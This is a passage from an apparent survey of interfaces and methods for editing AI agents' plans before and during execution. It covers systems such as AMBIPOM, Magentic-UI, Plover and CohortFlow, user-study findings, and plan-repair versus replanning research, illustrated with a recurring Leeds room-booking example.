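AMBIPOM, the graph editor described in that paper, updates the plan differently for each kind of edit. In the rules below, *P* is the current plan, *P′* is the plan after the edit, *S* is the selected part, and *Δ* is the change, either a graph operation or a message in words. "Planner" is the language model that writes the plans, *P* \ *S* is the plan without the selected part, and ⊕ joins two pieces.

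| Kind of edit | Rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | *P′* = apply(*P*, *Δ*) | Software makes exactly the change the user made |
| Text instruction, whole plan | *P′* = planner(*P*, *Δ*) | The model reads the plan and the message and writes a new plan |
| Text instruction, selected part | *P′* = planner(*S*, *Δ*) ⊕ (*P* \ *S*) | The model rewrites the selected part, and software joins it to the rest |
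| Assisted merge or split | *Δ* = planner(*S*), then *P′* = apply(*P*, *Δ*) | The model works out the change, and software makes it |

These three ways of editing differ mainly in how much of the new plan a language model writes. The model writes none of the plan after a direct edit and all of it after an instruction about the whole plan. When the user selects a part, the model can change only that part.

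In that case, AMBIPOM also gives the model only the selected steps and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest of the plan. The model must keep those connections unchanged. The developers left out the other steps and the earlier conversation because irrelevant detail could make the model break the required format more often.

### The Leeds change, made four ways

Suppose the user again wants the agent to choose the room nearest the station without paying for it, and retypes step 3 by hand. The interface inserts the new text exactly as typed and leaves every other step unchanged, so the user has to remember to add distances to step 2.

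If the user instead types "don't pay yet, and choose the room nearest the station" as an instruction about the whole plan, the model rewrites all five steps. It may well add distances to the spreadsheet without being asked, but it may also reword the invitation, or drop the prices because they no longer affect the choice. The user has to read the whole plan to find out what changed.

The user could select steps 2 and 3 and send the same message. The model can then make step 2 look up distances, while steps 1, 4 and 5 stay the same. But step 5 will still send an invitation to a room that nobody has paid for. The model can't add a check before the invitation goes out, because it can't see or change step 5.

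Finally, the user could split step 3 into choosing a room and paying for it. AMBIPOM's manual split makes two connected boxes, the first with the old inputs and the second with the old outputs. In the assisted version, the model decides how to divide the work. If the user then deletes the payment box, the arrow that carried the room's name to step 4 disappears too, and the user has to draw a new one.

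Merging steps 4 and 5 would shorten the plan but remove the chance to read the invitation before it goes out.

### Question, draft, revision, acceptance

Most systems offer these edits in a loop before the agent starts work. In Magentic-UI, once the user has answered any clarifying question, the orchestrator drafts a plan, sometimes after searching the web or saved plans. The user can keep editing the draft or asking for a new one, with or without a comment, until they accept it by pressing the accept button or typing "accept".

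A direct edit is less predictable here than in AMBIPOM. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the orchestrator writes an updated plan from the user's edited version and any comments, and the user then reviews the plan again. The model could therefore alter steps the user left alone, so it is worth rereading the whole plan before accepting it.

The Excel prototype that Kumar and colleagues built follows a similar loop but relies more on questions. Users answer them in the chat and can skip any they don't care about. The agent must not ask the same question twice. If it needs an answer that the user didn't give, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan. The researchers also gave planning and execution to separate agents, because a single agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was supposed to be planning.

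Users answered 88 of the 99 questions. On average, they stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and 0.7 after seeing the plan. The questions came first, so users had already stated most of what they wanted to add before they saw the plan. The lower number therefore doesn't mean that the plan was a poor way to draw out requirements.

Questions work less well when people don't know what they want until they see the options. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept a lower rating for meals at half the price, but can't say in advance how much lower. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn more by asking about preferences or by showing plans. They used a simulated user with hidden preferences and limited the agent to ten units of feedback. The agent then rewrote the request, and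 a separate planner looked for a plan that met it.

With the original request, the planner produced an acceptable plan in 12% of 88 travel tasks. That rose to 22% when the agent first asked the user about their preferences, and to 35% when it instead showed the user, one at a time, plans that didn't meet the original request. Most of the gain came from the first few plans. The planner reached 55% when the researchers wrote the right trade-off into the request, so even the better method fell 20 percentage points short.

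The result favours showing plans over only asking questions, but not over a mixture of approaches. Agents on the same model that were free to ask questions, show plans or check plans themselves reached 31% to 36%. The simulated user also had fixed preferences and judged every plan exactly, unlike real people. However, Zhang and colleagues compared its choices with those of 20 people in 12 scenarios. Most people agreed with it in 11 scenarios, and opinion was evenly split in the other.

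In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes a few draft plans based on the question and the rest of the document. This gives the researcher something concrete to react to from the start. They pick one plan and can then edit it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a researcher new to a topic picks the plan that begins with a list of concepts, because it would let her learn about the field and adjust the paper searches that follow.

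Once she has picked a plan, she can also use a short text instruction to ask the agent for alternatives to a single step. The studies of Cocoa compared the whole system with a chat interface, so they don't show how much the choice of drafts helped. In the Leeds task, the choice would help only if the drafts differed in a way that mattered to the user, such as a plan to find the cheapest room and a plan to find the nearest.

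### How people used AMBIPOM's edits

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* also reports a study of which types of edit people choose when every type is available. The researchers recruited 13 volunteers from within a US industrial research laboratory. Each person did eight tasks, four with AMBIPOM and four with a similar-looking basic version that offered only simple direct edits and text instructions about the whole plan. Seven people started with AMBIPOM and six with the basic version.

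Every task came with a plan that could contain errors. The participant had to correct the plan, run it and get the right answer to a question, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book or the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes.

The researchers expected the advanced edits (targeted text instructions, merges and splits) to lead to better plans, but they did not.

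| Average | Basic edits only | Basic and advanced edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Individual user operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Mental effort of direct edits, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

With 52 tasks in each condition, the gap in correct answers was four tasks, which is too small to show that the advanced edits did harm, especially with 13 people. There is also no sign that they improved the plans, even though people performed about 50% more operations. Participants did feel that editing took less effort.

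Among the advanced edits, assisted merges and splits were associated with better plans and more correct answers than targeted instructions. The researchers suggest that targeted instructions are harder to use well because the user has to select the right steps as well as describe the change. However, participants chose their own edits, so they may have used targeted instructions for harder repairs, which could also explain the difference.

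Five of the 13 participants named assisted merges and splits as their overall favourite, four named targeted instructions, and four named instructions about the whole plan. Nobody named manual edits, but people kept using them. They typically made a large change with a text instruction, fixed the details and connections by hand, and ran the plan again. Ten participants went through the plan box by box before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix.

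Participants sent 178 text instructions. In 169, they asked for a specific change, such as splitting a particular box or using another box's output. In the other nine, mostly sent while debugging, they described a fault and left the model to fix it. In the Leeds task, "split step 3 into choosing and paying" asks for a specific change, whereas "this pays before I've seen the room" describes a fault.

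Most of the time, then, the user had already worked out what was wrong and how to fix it, and the model only made the change. This may be partly because the participants used language models every day and worked on plans with definite errors and questions with definite answers. Someone with less experience may see that a plan is wrong without knowing how to fix it.

### Effort, control and the risk of a broken plan

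Participants chose how to edit the plan by weighing the work involved against the risk that the model would damage it. Manual edits gave them the most control. In the basic version, they rated manual edits at 6.4 out of 7 for matching what they intended, compared with 5.6 for text instructions. But manual edits required rewriting descriptions, choosing inputs and drawing arrows, so participants mostly used them for small repairs.

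Instructions about the whole plan took the least work to write but the most to check. One participant compared using them to rolling dice and avoided them for fear of wrecking the plan. Targeted instructions and assisted merges and splits were a compromise, because the model did the rewriting but could change only the selected steps.

The fear may have been somewhat exaggerated, since whole-plan instructions generally gave more accurate plans than targeted ones in the developers' separate benchmark. But users also need to see what a rewrite has changed. AMBIPOM lists the boxes it has added or removed, and one participant asked for a visual comparison of the old and new plans. The six people who tried an early version of *Plover* raised similar problems, which led its designers to recommend clearer summaries of each revision and a way to change one step without regenerating the whole plan.

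Participants also checked less as the session went on. Many recalculated figures and inspected the results of individual steps at first, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Before the study, they had rated their own habit of verifying a language model's answers at 5.3 out of 7.

The researchers link the decline in checking to tiredness and note that trust rose at the same time, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, because the first was about information from language models in general and the second was about assisted merges and splits. A tired user is likely to prefer the whole-plan instruction because it is quick to write, but it is also the edit that most needs checking.

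These findings may not apply widely, since the participants were probably colleagues of the developers. The planner ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might damage plans less often, which would make text instructions more worthwhile. The tasks were also short and had right answers, so the study can't show which edits work best for a plan that depends on taste or takes hours to run.

### Correcting the task instead of its steps

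The edits described so far all change the steps. But the Leeds user mainly cares that the room is near the station and that nobody pays yet, and may have no opinion about which steps achieve this. Some systems instead let the user correct the definition of the task, and the system then works out which steps have to change.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of change to a task's definition. The user can add a requirement, narrow one, replace one (asking for the nearest room instead of the cheapest, for example), cancel one or change the order of the work. To see how much each kind matters, the researchers included an agent that ignored the change. It scored 3.19 for quality when the user had added a requirement, but only 1.50 when they had replaced one and 1.07 when they had changed the order. The best score by any method was 4.94. An agent that misses an addition may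 still do useful work, but one that misses a replacement does something the user no longer wants.

*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical research, where clinicians need lists of patients who meet certain criteria. In its worked example, a clinician asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension. The agent stores this as two conditions joined by "or", and software turns them into database searches. The clinician then adds, "Patients must be under 40 years old."

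A language model interprets the correction, but it doesn't rewrite the whole definition. It produces only the change, which is to add an age condition and join it to everything else with "and". Ordinary software merges this into the stored definition, which becomes:

(diabetes OR hypertension) AND under 40

The software then compares the new definition with the work already done. It keeps the lists of patients with diabetes and hypertension, runs a new search on age, and recombines the results. In another test, the researchers increased the permitted gap between a high potassium reading and a medical procedure from 7 to 14 days. The software kept both sets of records and redid only the comparison of dates and the steps that depended on it. The clinician never edited a step in either case.

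Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 scenarios with 126 corrections, based on the entry criteria of real clinical trials. They compared it with a version that used the same small language model but rewrote the whole definition after each correction. Accuracy on individual requirements was about the same, at 77.0% for the local change and 76.4% for the full rewrite, but the local change was faster. A correction made after the agent had finished took 17 seconds on average instead of 49, and one made while it was working took 39 seconds instead of 70.

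The weak point was combining the requirements correctly. The same three conditions could also be read as "diabetes, or hypertension and under 40", which would include 70-year-olds with diabetes. The logic was right in 86% of cases with local changes and 94% with full rewrites, but with only 35 cases, that gap could be due to chance. The local version also handled vague corrections badly. Eight of them called for a clarifying question, which the local version asked once and the full rewrite asked four times.

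The researchers wrote the corrections themselves with help from an AI model, so clinicians' own corrections might be messier. A stronger model might also make fewer mistakes with the logic. The bigger limit is that the approach only works for tasks whose definitions fit into fields, as diagnoses, ages and test results do. It also can't replace edits to the steps. "Don't pay yet" works well in the definition, because it would still apply if the agent rewrote its plan. But "I'll write the invitation myself" assigns a particular step, so the user needs to see the steps to say it.

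A user can also build up the definition before any work begins. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, do this for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The agent turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics with five main branches, including core functions, business rules and user experience design. It works through the tree one topic at a time, mostly asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. After each topic, the agent records the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to match them. At the end, it writes the full specification.

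The researchers tested with simulated users and 37 websites, and scored each specification by the share of intended requirements it met. With GPT-5, the tree scored 0.67, an ordinary conversation scored 0.50, and the coding agent Codex, which asked no questions, scored 0.48. The headline gain of 54% over an ordinary conversation is from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored 0.62 and Claude Code scored 0.60 without asking any questions, so the questions helped very little.

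These simulated users also had an easier job than most people would, because each worked from a complete description of the website it was supposed to want. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert to try the method on 10 cases, and the specifications improved as that person answered more questions. But the researchers had supplied the requirements there too, so the person did not have to work out what they wanted.

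## Changing the plan while the agent is working

Before the agent starts, an edit only has to change the plan. Once the agent is working, an edit can arrive too late, or the agent may receive it but keep following the old plan. The edit may also contradict something the agent has already done, such as paying for a room.

### Magentic-UI's loop

In Magentic-UI, the orchestrator directs several other agents, including the browser agent, WebSurfer, and Coder, which writes and runs code. Once the user accepts the plan, the orchestrator repeats a loop, which Mozannar and colleagues publish as an algorithm. In plain words, it is:

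```
repeat:
    assess progress on the current step
    if the plan needs to change:
        write a new plan and ask the user to approve it
    otherwise:
        if the current step is complete:
            move to the next step, or give the final answer if there is none
        send an instruction to one of the agents
```

The language model writes each assessment. It covers whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. Ordinary software then follows the matching branch. If the cheapest room sold out, the Leeds plan might go through the loop like this:

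| Round | Assessment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1 has not started | WebSurfer searches for rooms |
| 2 | Step 1 is incomplete, with two rooms found | WebSurfer looks for a third |
| 3 | Step 1 is complete | Coder makes the spreadsheet (step 2) |
| 4 | Step 2 is complete | WebSurfer tries to book the cheapest room (step 3) |
| 5 | The room has gone, so the plan needs to change | The orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it |

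The plan itself changes only in round 5. Three of the 12 people in Magentic-UI's user study found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change. But the extra approval lets the user check that the orchestrator understood the request.

### When a change takes effect

After pausing Magentic-UI, a user resumes it by sending a message. Pausing is useful because, between two assessments, WebSurfer can take several actions in the browser on a single instruction, and Coder can try up to three times to fix code that fails.

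The published algorithm has no separate stage for the user's message, so the message can change the plan only if the orchestrator decides at its next assessment that the plan needs to change. Suppose the user pauses during step 1 and types "it needs step-free access". The orchestrator may write a new plan that includes the requirement, or it may keep the plan and tell WebSurfer to look for rooms with step-free access. The search improves either way, but if the orchestrator keeps the plan, the requirement appears only in the conversation. If the chosen room later sells out, the model has to find the requirement there when it writes a new plan.

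Users can also take control immediately by clicking in the agent's browser, and the interface asks them to tell the agent about anything they change. If a user selects a different room without mentioning it, the agent's plan is still to book the cheapest one. Users can also intervene at action guards, when the agent is already waiting, but they can only approve or refuse the action. Four of the 12 participants wanted a third option.

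Some coding agents hold a new message in a queue while they finish what they are doing. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in 5,825 recorded sessions with real users. In 118 of them, the agent visibly kept working while a message waited. The median overlap with the agent's response was 5.5 seconds, which is long enough for an agent to submit a payment. About 5% of the overlaps lasted around a minute or more, and the longest lasted 14 minutes. The researchers read 30 of the waiting messages and judged 20 to be real changes to the task.

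Qi and colleagues also propose a rule for a step that is already running when an edit arrives. Their software records what each step has read. If the edit changes something the running step relied on, the software cancels the step. Otherwise the step continues, but the software holds back the step's effects on the outside world until it has checked for further edits. In the Leeds example, changing the number of guests would cancel the search for rooms, but changing the wording of the invitation would not.

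No outdated result or action got through in 300 runs designed to cause such clashes. The rule works best when the software has an exact record of what each step reads, which a plan written in plain sentences doesn't provide. When the record is incomplete, the software redoes more of the work, and in the worst case starts again.

### Plover: fixed history, editable remainder

Plover separates the past from the future more strictly. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues) writes the plan at time *t* as

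*P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

where *C*ₜ holds the executed steps and *U*ₜ the pending ones. When new input *X*ₜ arrives, the planner produces *P*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*P*ₜ, *X*ₜ), on the condition that

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ

A revision can change only the steps that the agent hasn't executed. If the Leeds agent has finished steps 1 and 2, an edit can affect only steps 3, 4 and 5. The designers wrote this rule into the planner's prompt and output format. The planner is a language model, so it could still break the rule unless software also compared the old and new lists of steps.

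Users can revise the pending steps by editing the plan directly, typing an instruction such as "skip this step and go to export", or drawing on a screenshot of the agent's screen. Drawing helps when the agent has clicked the wrong one of several similar menus, because the right one is hard to describe in words. Plover sends the planner the marked screenshot and the coordinates of a box around the marks, and the planner gives the marks priority over the text.

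The planner then changes one step, a few consecutive steps or the whole remaining plan, and is meant to make the smallest change that works. Plover shows the proposed plan beside the current one, with a summary of the differences, for the user to approve. It also lists the constraints it has inferred from the user's requests. In the Leeds example, a user could check that list for "do not pay yet".

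All six people who tried an early version found drawing more precise than words for pointing at something on the screen, though several were unsure how a drawing would affect the plan. One person thought the proposal was a list of additions to the current plan, when it was a replacement. A user who made that mistake could approve a proposal without noticing that it had dropped a step.

Plover can also propose a change without any input from the user, when the agent seems to be stuck:

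1. Software reduces each action to a type, such as click, scroll or wait, and looks for a repeating sequence.
2. If it finds one, it compares the last three screenshots to see whether the screen has changed.
3. If the screen looks unchanged, it stops the current step and marks it as failed.
4. The model then proposes a recovery step and gives a reason of one or two sentences.

The screenshot check is meant to keep ordinary waiting and retrying from counting as failure, but its published threshold looks too high. The software turns each screenshot into a short fingerprint and treats the screen as changed only if consecutive fingerprints differ by more than 40 bits. The paper's evaluation uses 64-bit fingerprints of this type. If this check does too, even two unrelated images would differ by only about 32 bits on average, so an agent scrolling normally through a long list of venues might look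 stuck.

Because the history is fixed, users can't correct a completed step. If the agent booked the wrong room in step 3, the user has to add a new step to cancel the booking. In the designers' own repair tests, two of the three runs they could not rescue had started from a faulty plan. Users can also take over the mouse and keyboard, but *Plover* does not yet add what they do to the plan.

### Cocoa: one step at a time or all at once

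Cocoa also follows computational notebooks in how it runs a plan, and Feng and colleagues give the user two modes:

- In continuous running, the user presses "Run all" and the agent works through the plan until it reaches the end or a step assigned to the user.
- In stepwise running, the user starts each step and can inspect and correct its result before starting the next.

The user can switch modes partway through the plan. "Run remaining" lets the agent continue through the remaining steps, and "Pause after this step" stops it at the end of the current step.

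"Pause after this step" lets the current step finish, whereas a pause in Magentic-UI interrupts it. The user can then review a complete result instead of a half-finished search or table. This suits a literature search but would be the wrong control during a payment.

The user can also go back and change an earlier step. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a researcher notices an interesting author partway through, rewrites a step to look up that author's papers, and reruns it. Cocoa then reruns every later step with the new papers. This is safe because Cocoa's agent mostly searches a database and writes text, so a second run takes time but leaves nothing to undo.

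### Why an edit may not bind

Ten of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study changed some aspect of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that it did not take in their changes, and one of them said "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four others found that it followed plans faithfully. Mozannar and colleagues do not trace the causes of the complaints, but the way such agents work suggests several possible ones.

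After a user changes the plan, the agent may still have the old one. A language model works from its context, the text it has received so far, and a new message normally goes at the end without replacing anything. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limitation of current coding agents, whose users can only add to the conversation and can't return to an earlier step of the run. In the Leeds example, the context would contain "book the cheapest and pay by card", perhaps repeated in several progress reports, followed by a single instruction not to pay. The model has to recognise that this instruction overrides the earlier text, and do so again at every later step.

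The agent may also treat the edit as a suggestion. KISS Sorcar, a programming assistant, lets users send a message to any agent while it runs and passes the message on as additional guidance, according to *KISS Sorcar* (2026). This works even with other companies' agents, such as Claude Code, because adding a message doesn't require access to the agent's plan. But without that access, the software can't guarantee that the plan changes. Magentic-UI stores a plan, but its orchestrator still decides whether a message calls for a new one.

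An edit can also take effect and later be lost. When Magentic-UI replans, the published algorithm passes on the task, the latest assessment and the plan up to the current step, but not the pending steps. Suppose the user has changed step 3 to "hold the room nearest the station, without paying", and WebSurfer then runs into trouble during step 1. The orchestrator writes a new plan, and step 3 may go back to paying by card unless the orchestrator recovers the user's wording from the conversation. The user would have to notice this when approving the new plan. Three participants asked for plan changes to be more visible, which would help here.

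A more reliable design stores the plan outside the conversation and gives the executing agent only the current version. Plover partly does this. Its executor works from the approved plan, but its planner still receives the full history of earlier plans. Even an agent that has only the current plan may not follow it, and the models Oota and colleagues tested often departed from theirs.

### Going back to an earlier step

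Four of the 12 Magentic-UI participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who had a similar problem. If they let an agent continue after a mistake, the mistake could spread, but if they restarted the agent, they lost correct work.

Whether an agent can go back depends on what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, which also removes the old plan. The world is harder to restore, and the paper sorts actions into four classes by how far their effects can be undone. Applied to the Leeds plan, they look like this:

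| Step | Class | What going back requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find three rooms | Idempotent (changes nothing) | Nothing |
| 2. Make the spreadsheet | Reversible | Deleting the file |
| 3. Book and pay | Compensable if the venue gives refunds, otherwise irreversible | Cancelling, perhaps for a fee |
| 4. Write the invitation | Reversible | Deleting the draft |
| 5. Send it | Compensable | Sending a correction to the guests |

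Suppose the agent has finished all five steps when the user asks for the room nearest the station. Rerunning from step 2 then means cancelling a booking and writing to the guests again, as well as making a new spreadsheet. A better planner couldn't avoid the cancellation or the second email, because the payment and the first email have already gone out.

The paper proposes that the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undo that action and everything after it as far as possible, and plan again from there. In the Leeds example, the earliest conflict is the booking. Restarting from step 1 would repeat a search that is still useful, while going back only to step 4 would leave the wrong room booked. The paper proves that going back to the earliest conflict has the lowest combined cost of undoing and discarding work, provided that going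 back further never costs less.

The rule doesn't check reversible actions for conflicts, so it would keep the old spreadsheet, which has no distances. The model would have to detect the missing distances when it planned again. The rule also undoes everything after the conflict, including work the change doesn't affect.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. They timed each change so that it contradicted something the agent had already done. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

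| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Undoing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Add the change to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |

Going back to the conflict gave results of about the same quality as starting again and discarded far less work. With a real venue and real guests, it would also mean fewer cancellations and apologies. However, it used more computing, at about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 117,000 for a full restart.

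If the user's message is just added to the end of the conversation, the agent carries on from where it is. This worked about as well as going back when the user had added a requirement, scoring 3.63 against 3.60. When the user had narrowed a requirement, carrying on scored 1.92 against 2.72 for going back. Some of that gap comes from effects of earlier actions that nobody undid, so the test doesn't show how often the model misread the change. The tools were also simulated, and a real venue may refuse to cancel.

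Rerunning is much simpler when the agent works in a closed space. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent that watches a data-analysis agent, summarises its steps and flags suspicious ones. In the paper's example, the analysis agent has deleted every row of sales data with a missing value and gone on to build a forecast. The user clicks "Revise" on the deletion step and chooses to keep the incomplete rows. MUSE then tells the analysis agent to redo that step and everything after it, overwriting any files that are no longer valid.

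All of this happens in the session's own folder, so overwriting a file affects nobody else. The five people who used MUSE in the study pressed "Revise" 10 times over 10 tasks. People who used the two comparison interfaces said they had to wait for the whole analysis to finish before they could correct it. The restart is still a text instruction, though, so it relies on the analysis agent to redo the right steps.

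Agents that act outside such a folder need to tell the user what a rerun will and won't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback window for agents that operate ordinary applications. Before the agent changes anything, the window lists the steps it would replay or restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. For the Leeds task, the window might show that the agent can remake the spreadsheet but can't reverse the payment.

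### Branches

Rerunning a step usually replaces the old results with new ones that may be worse, while branching keeps both. Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace shows a coding agent's run as a diagram. The user can start a new branch from an earlier step and type a correction, and the work before that step carries over. In a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with the diagram than with ordinary logs, but that comparison did not test branching.

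Plover keeps branches of the plan and shows each approved revision as a row in a chart. Each row has a label for what caused the revision, such as an instruction from the user or a recovery from a stuck step, and a line back to the version it came from. If step 3 has gone back to paying by card, the user could look up which revision changed it.

Branches work well for files, because each branch can have its own copy. A Leeds user could rank a spreadsheet by price in one branch and by distance in another, then compare them before choosing. But both branches would share the same bank card and the same 12 guests. If the agent pays for a room in one branch, the money is spent in both.

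For that reason, it helps to put the steps that are hard to undo as late as possible, as *Revisable by Design* also recommends. In the original Leeds plan, the agent pays for the room in step 3 of 5. It could instead hold a room, draft the invitation and pay just before sending it. If the hold is free, the user could change their mind during the first four steps without losing money.

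## After an edit: repairing the rest of the plan or planning again

A change to one step can make later steps wrong. After the Leeds user changes step 3 to hold the room nearest the station without paying, an agent that leaves steps 4 and 5 unchanged will still invite 12 people to a room that the venue could give to somebody else. Rewriting both steps may fix this, but it discards steps the user had already agreed to and gives the user new ones to read.

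Planning researchers were comparing these two responses, plan repair and replanning, long before language models wrote plans.

### Counting the steps that change

The comparison needs a number for how much of the old plan survives. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, counted the actions that appear in one plan but not in the other. If *P* is the old plan and *P′* the new one, the distance between them is

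*D*(*P*, *P′*) = |*P* \ *P′*| + |*P′* \ *P*|

The first term counts the removed steps, and the second counts the new ones. A smaller distance means a more stable plan. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), the word "stability" is used by analogy with control theory.

The table gives the distance for three changes to the Leeds plan, all made after the agent has finished steps 1 and 2.

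| Change | Steps gone | Steps new | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user rewrites step 3, and the agent keeps steps 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The user rewrites step 3, and the agent writes steps 4 and 5 again in new words | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The user moves the meeting to York, and the agent adds two steps before step 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the York plan, the new steps find three rooms in York and list their prices. The agent keeps all five old steps word for word, so the distance is as small as it was for the rewrite of step 3. But "the cheapest", "the room" and "it" now refer to a room in another city and an invitation to go there. The user agreed to steps 3, 4 and 5 when those steps meant something else.

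A formal planner would not make this mistake, because each of its actions names the room it books, so booking a York room and booking a Leeds room would count as different actions. The mistake comes from applying the count to loosely worded sentences, which can also exaggerate a change. If "send it" becomes "email the invitation to the guests", the count rises by two, although the agent will do the same thing.

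A small distance also doesn't make a plan correct. The plan that only replaces step 3 still has no step that looks up how far each room is from the station. Adding that step raises the distance from 2 to 3 and gives a better plan.

In *Plan proximity*, Patrón and Birch (2009) pointed out two more gaps, which also affect formal plans. The count doesn't reflect the order of the steps or the plan's outcome. If the user swapped steps 3 and 4, so that the agent wrote the invitation before booking a room, the distance would be 0.

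Their alternative has two parts. For the plan difference, they find the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both plans, count the steps left over in each, and divide by the total number of steps in the two plans. Swapping steps 3 and 4 leaves over one step in each plan, which gives 2/10, or 0.2. For the state difference, they list facts that could be true when the plan ends and take the share that differ. The two combine as

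proximity = 1 − *α* × plan difference − (1 − *α*) × state difference

where *α* sets the balance and is normally 0.5. A proximity of 1 means that the plans match.

Suppose the list has five facts: the agent has secured a room, the venue has taken payment, the room is in Leeds, the room is in York, and the guests have an invitation. The rewrite of step 3 changes one of them and scores 0.80. The move to York changes two and scores 0.72, so it now counts as the bigger change. But this ranking depends on the list. With 95 more facts that stay the same, York scores 0.907 and the rewrite 0.895, so York counts as the smaller change again. A language-model agent also has no such list. Neither measure gives extra weight to steps that matter more, so replacing the payment counts the same as replacing the spreadsheet.

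### Repair compared with a fresh start

Fox and colleagues argued that plan stability matters because the people and programs that work with a planner rely on its plans being predictable. They adapted an existing planner, LPG, to repair plans and compared this with planning from scratch. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that, in one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Replanning sometimes kept only 15% to 20% of a plan. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

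Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that repairing a plan isn't guaranteed to take less computing time than planning from scratch. In the worst case, the two are equally hard, and repair can be even harder if the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible. Such a planner can't stop at the first plan that works, because it must also rule out every plan that would preserve more steps.

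The theorem is about the hardest planning problems, so it doesn't imply that repair is slow on ordinary ones. Gerevini and Serina (2010) note that adapting a plan can in practice be much more efficient than generating one, especially when the plan needs few changes. The theorem also covers only the computer's work. For a five-step plan, the user's reading time probably matters more, and repair can reduce that time even when it saves no computing.

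Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared the approaches on travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted. The researchers then made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. They made one item unavailable in 500 cases, and two or three at once in another 200. They tested these methods:

- Replanning: a language model lists the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary without looking at the old one.
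- Classical repair: software finds the action that can no longer happen and replaces the part of the plan around it, then a larger part if that fails. It uses no language model.
- Local editing: a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary, within a limited number of rounds.

The replanning figures below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best of the three models at replanning. The local editing figures are ranges across all three.

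| | Replanning | Classical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item lost: success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 67.0–88.6% |
| One item lost: changes made | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One item lost: share of itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 92–93% |
| Several items lost: success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0–75.5% |
| Several items lost: changes made | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Several items lost: share of itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 86–87% |

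No valid itinerary existed in 125 of the single-loss cases, and a method succeeded on those if it recognised this. The figures for changes and for the share kept cover only successful repairs.

When one item was lost, replanning and classical repair succeeded almost equally often, but the replanner made more than six changes where one was enough. A traveller who lost a flight might also get a different hotel and different museums. When several items were lost, replanning succeeded in eight more cases out of 200. Classical repair reached its five-minute limit in 12 of those cases, which may account for much of the difference.

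Local editing changed the plan as little as classical repair did but failed more often. With Gemini and one lost item, it also used about 17 times as many tokens as replanning, so a small edit to the plan can still take a lot of computing.

Yuan and colleagues could have told the solver to stay close to the old itinerary but did not, so these results show how replanning performs when the planner ignores the accepted plan. The study also covers only outside disruptions that leave the traveller's wishes unchanged. A user who moves a meeting to York has changed the task, and keeping 93% of the old plan might then be a mistake.

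### When a language model rewrites the plan

A language model can read the old plan while it writes the new one, which puts it somewhere between repair and a fresh start. The benchmark in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, where a model repairs damaged plans from written instructions, tests several versions of this. AMBIPOM's developers began with 200 correct plans, 50 for each of four kinds of question, and made 1,150 damaged versions, for example by deleting a box, giving it to the wrong agent or splitting it in two. They then compared these ways of making the repair:

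- Whole plan: the model reads and rewrites everything.
- Selected part: as with AMBIPOM's targeted instructions, the model sees and rewrites only the damaged part and keeps its connections.
- Selected part, full view: the model reads the whole plan but rewrites only that part.
- Edit operations: the model reads the whole plan and writes a list of operations, such as adding a box or an arrow, which software carries out.

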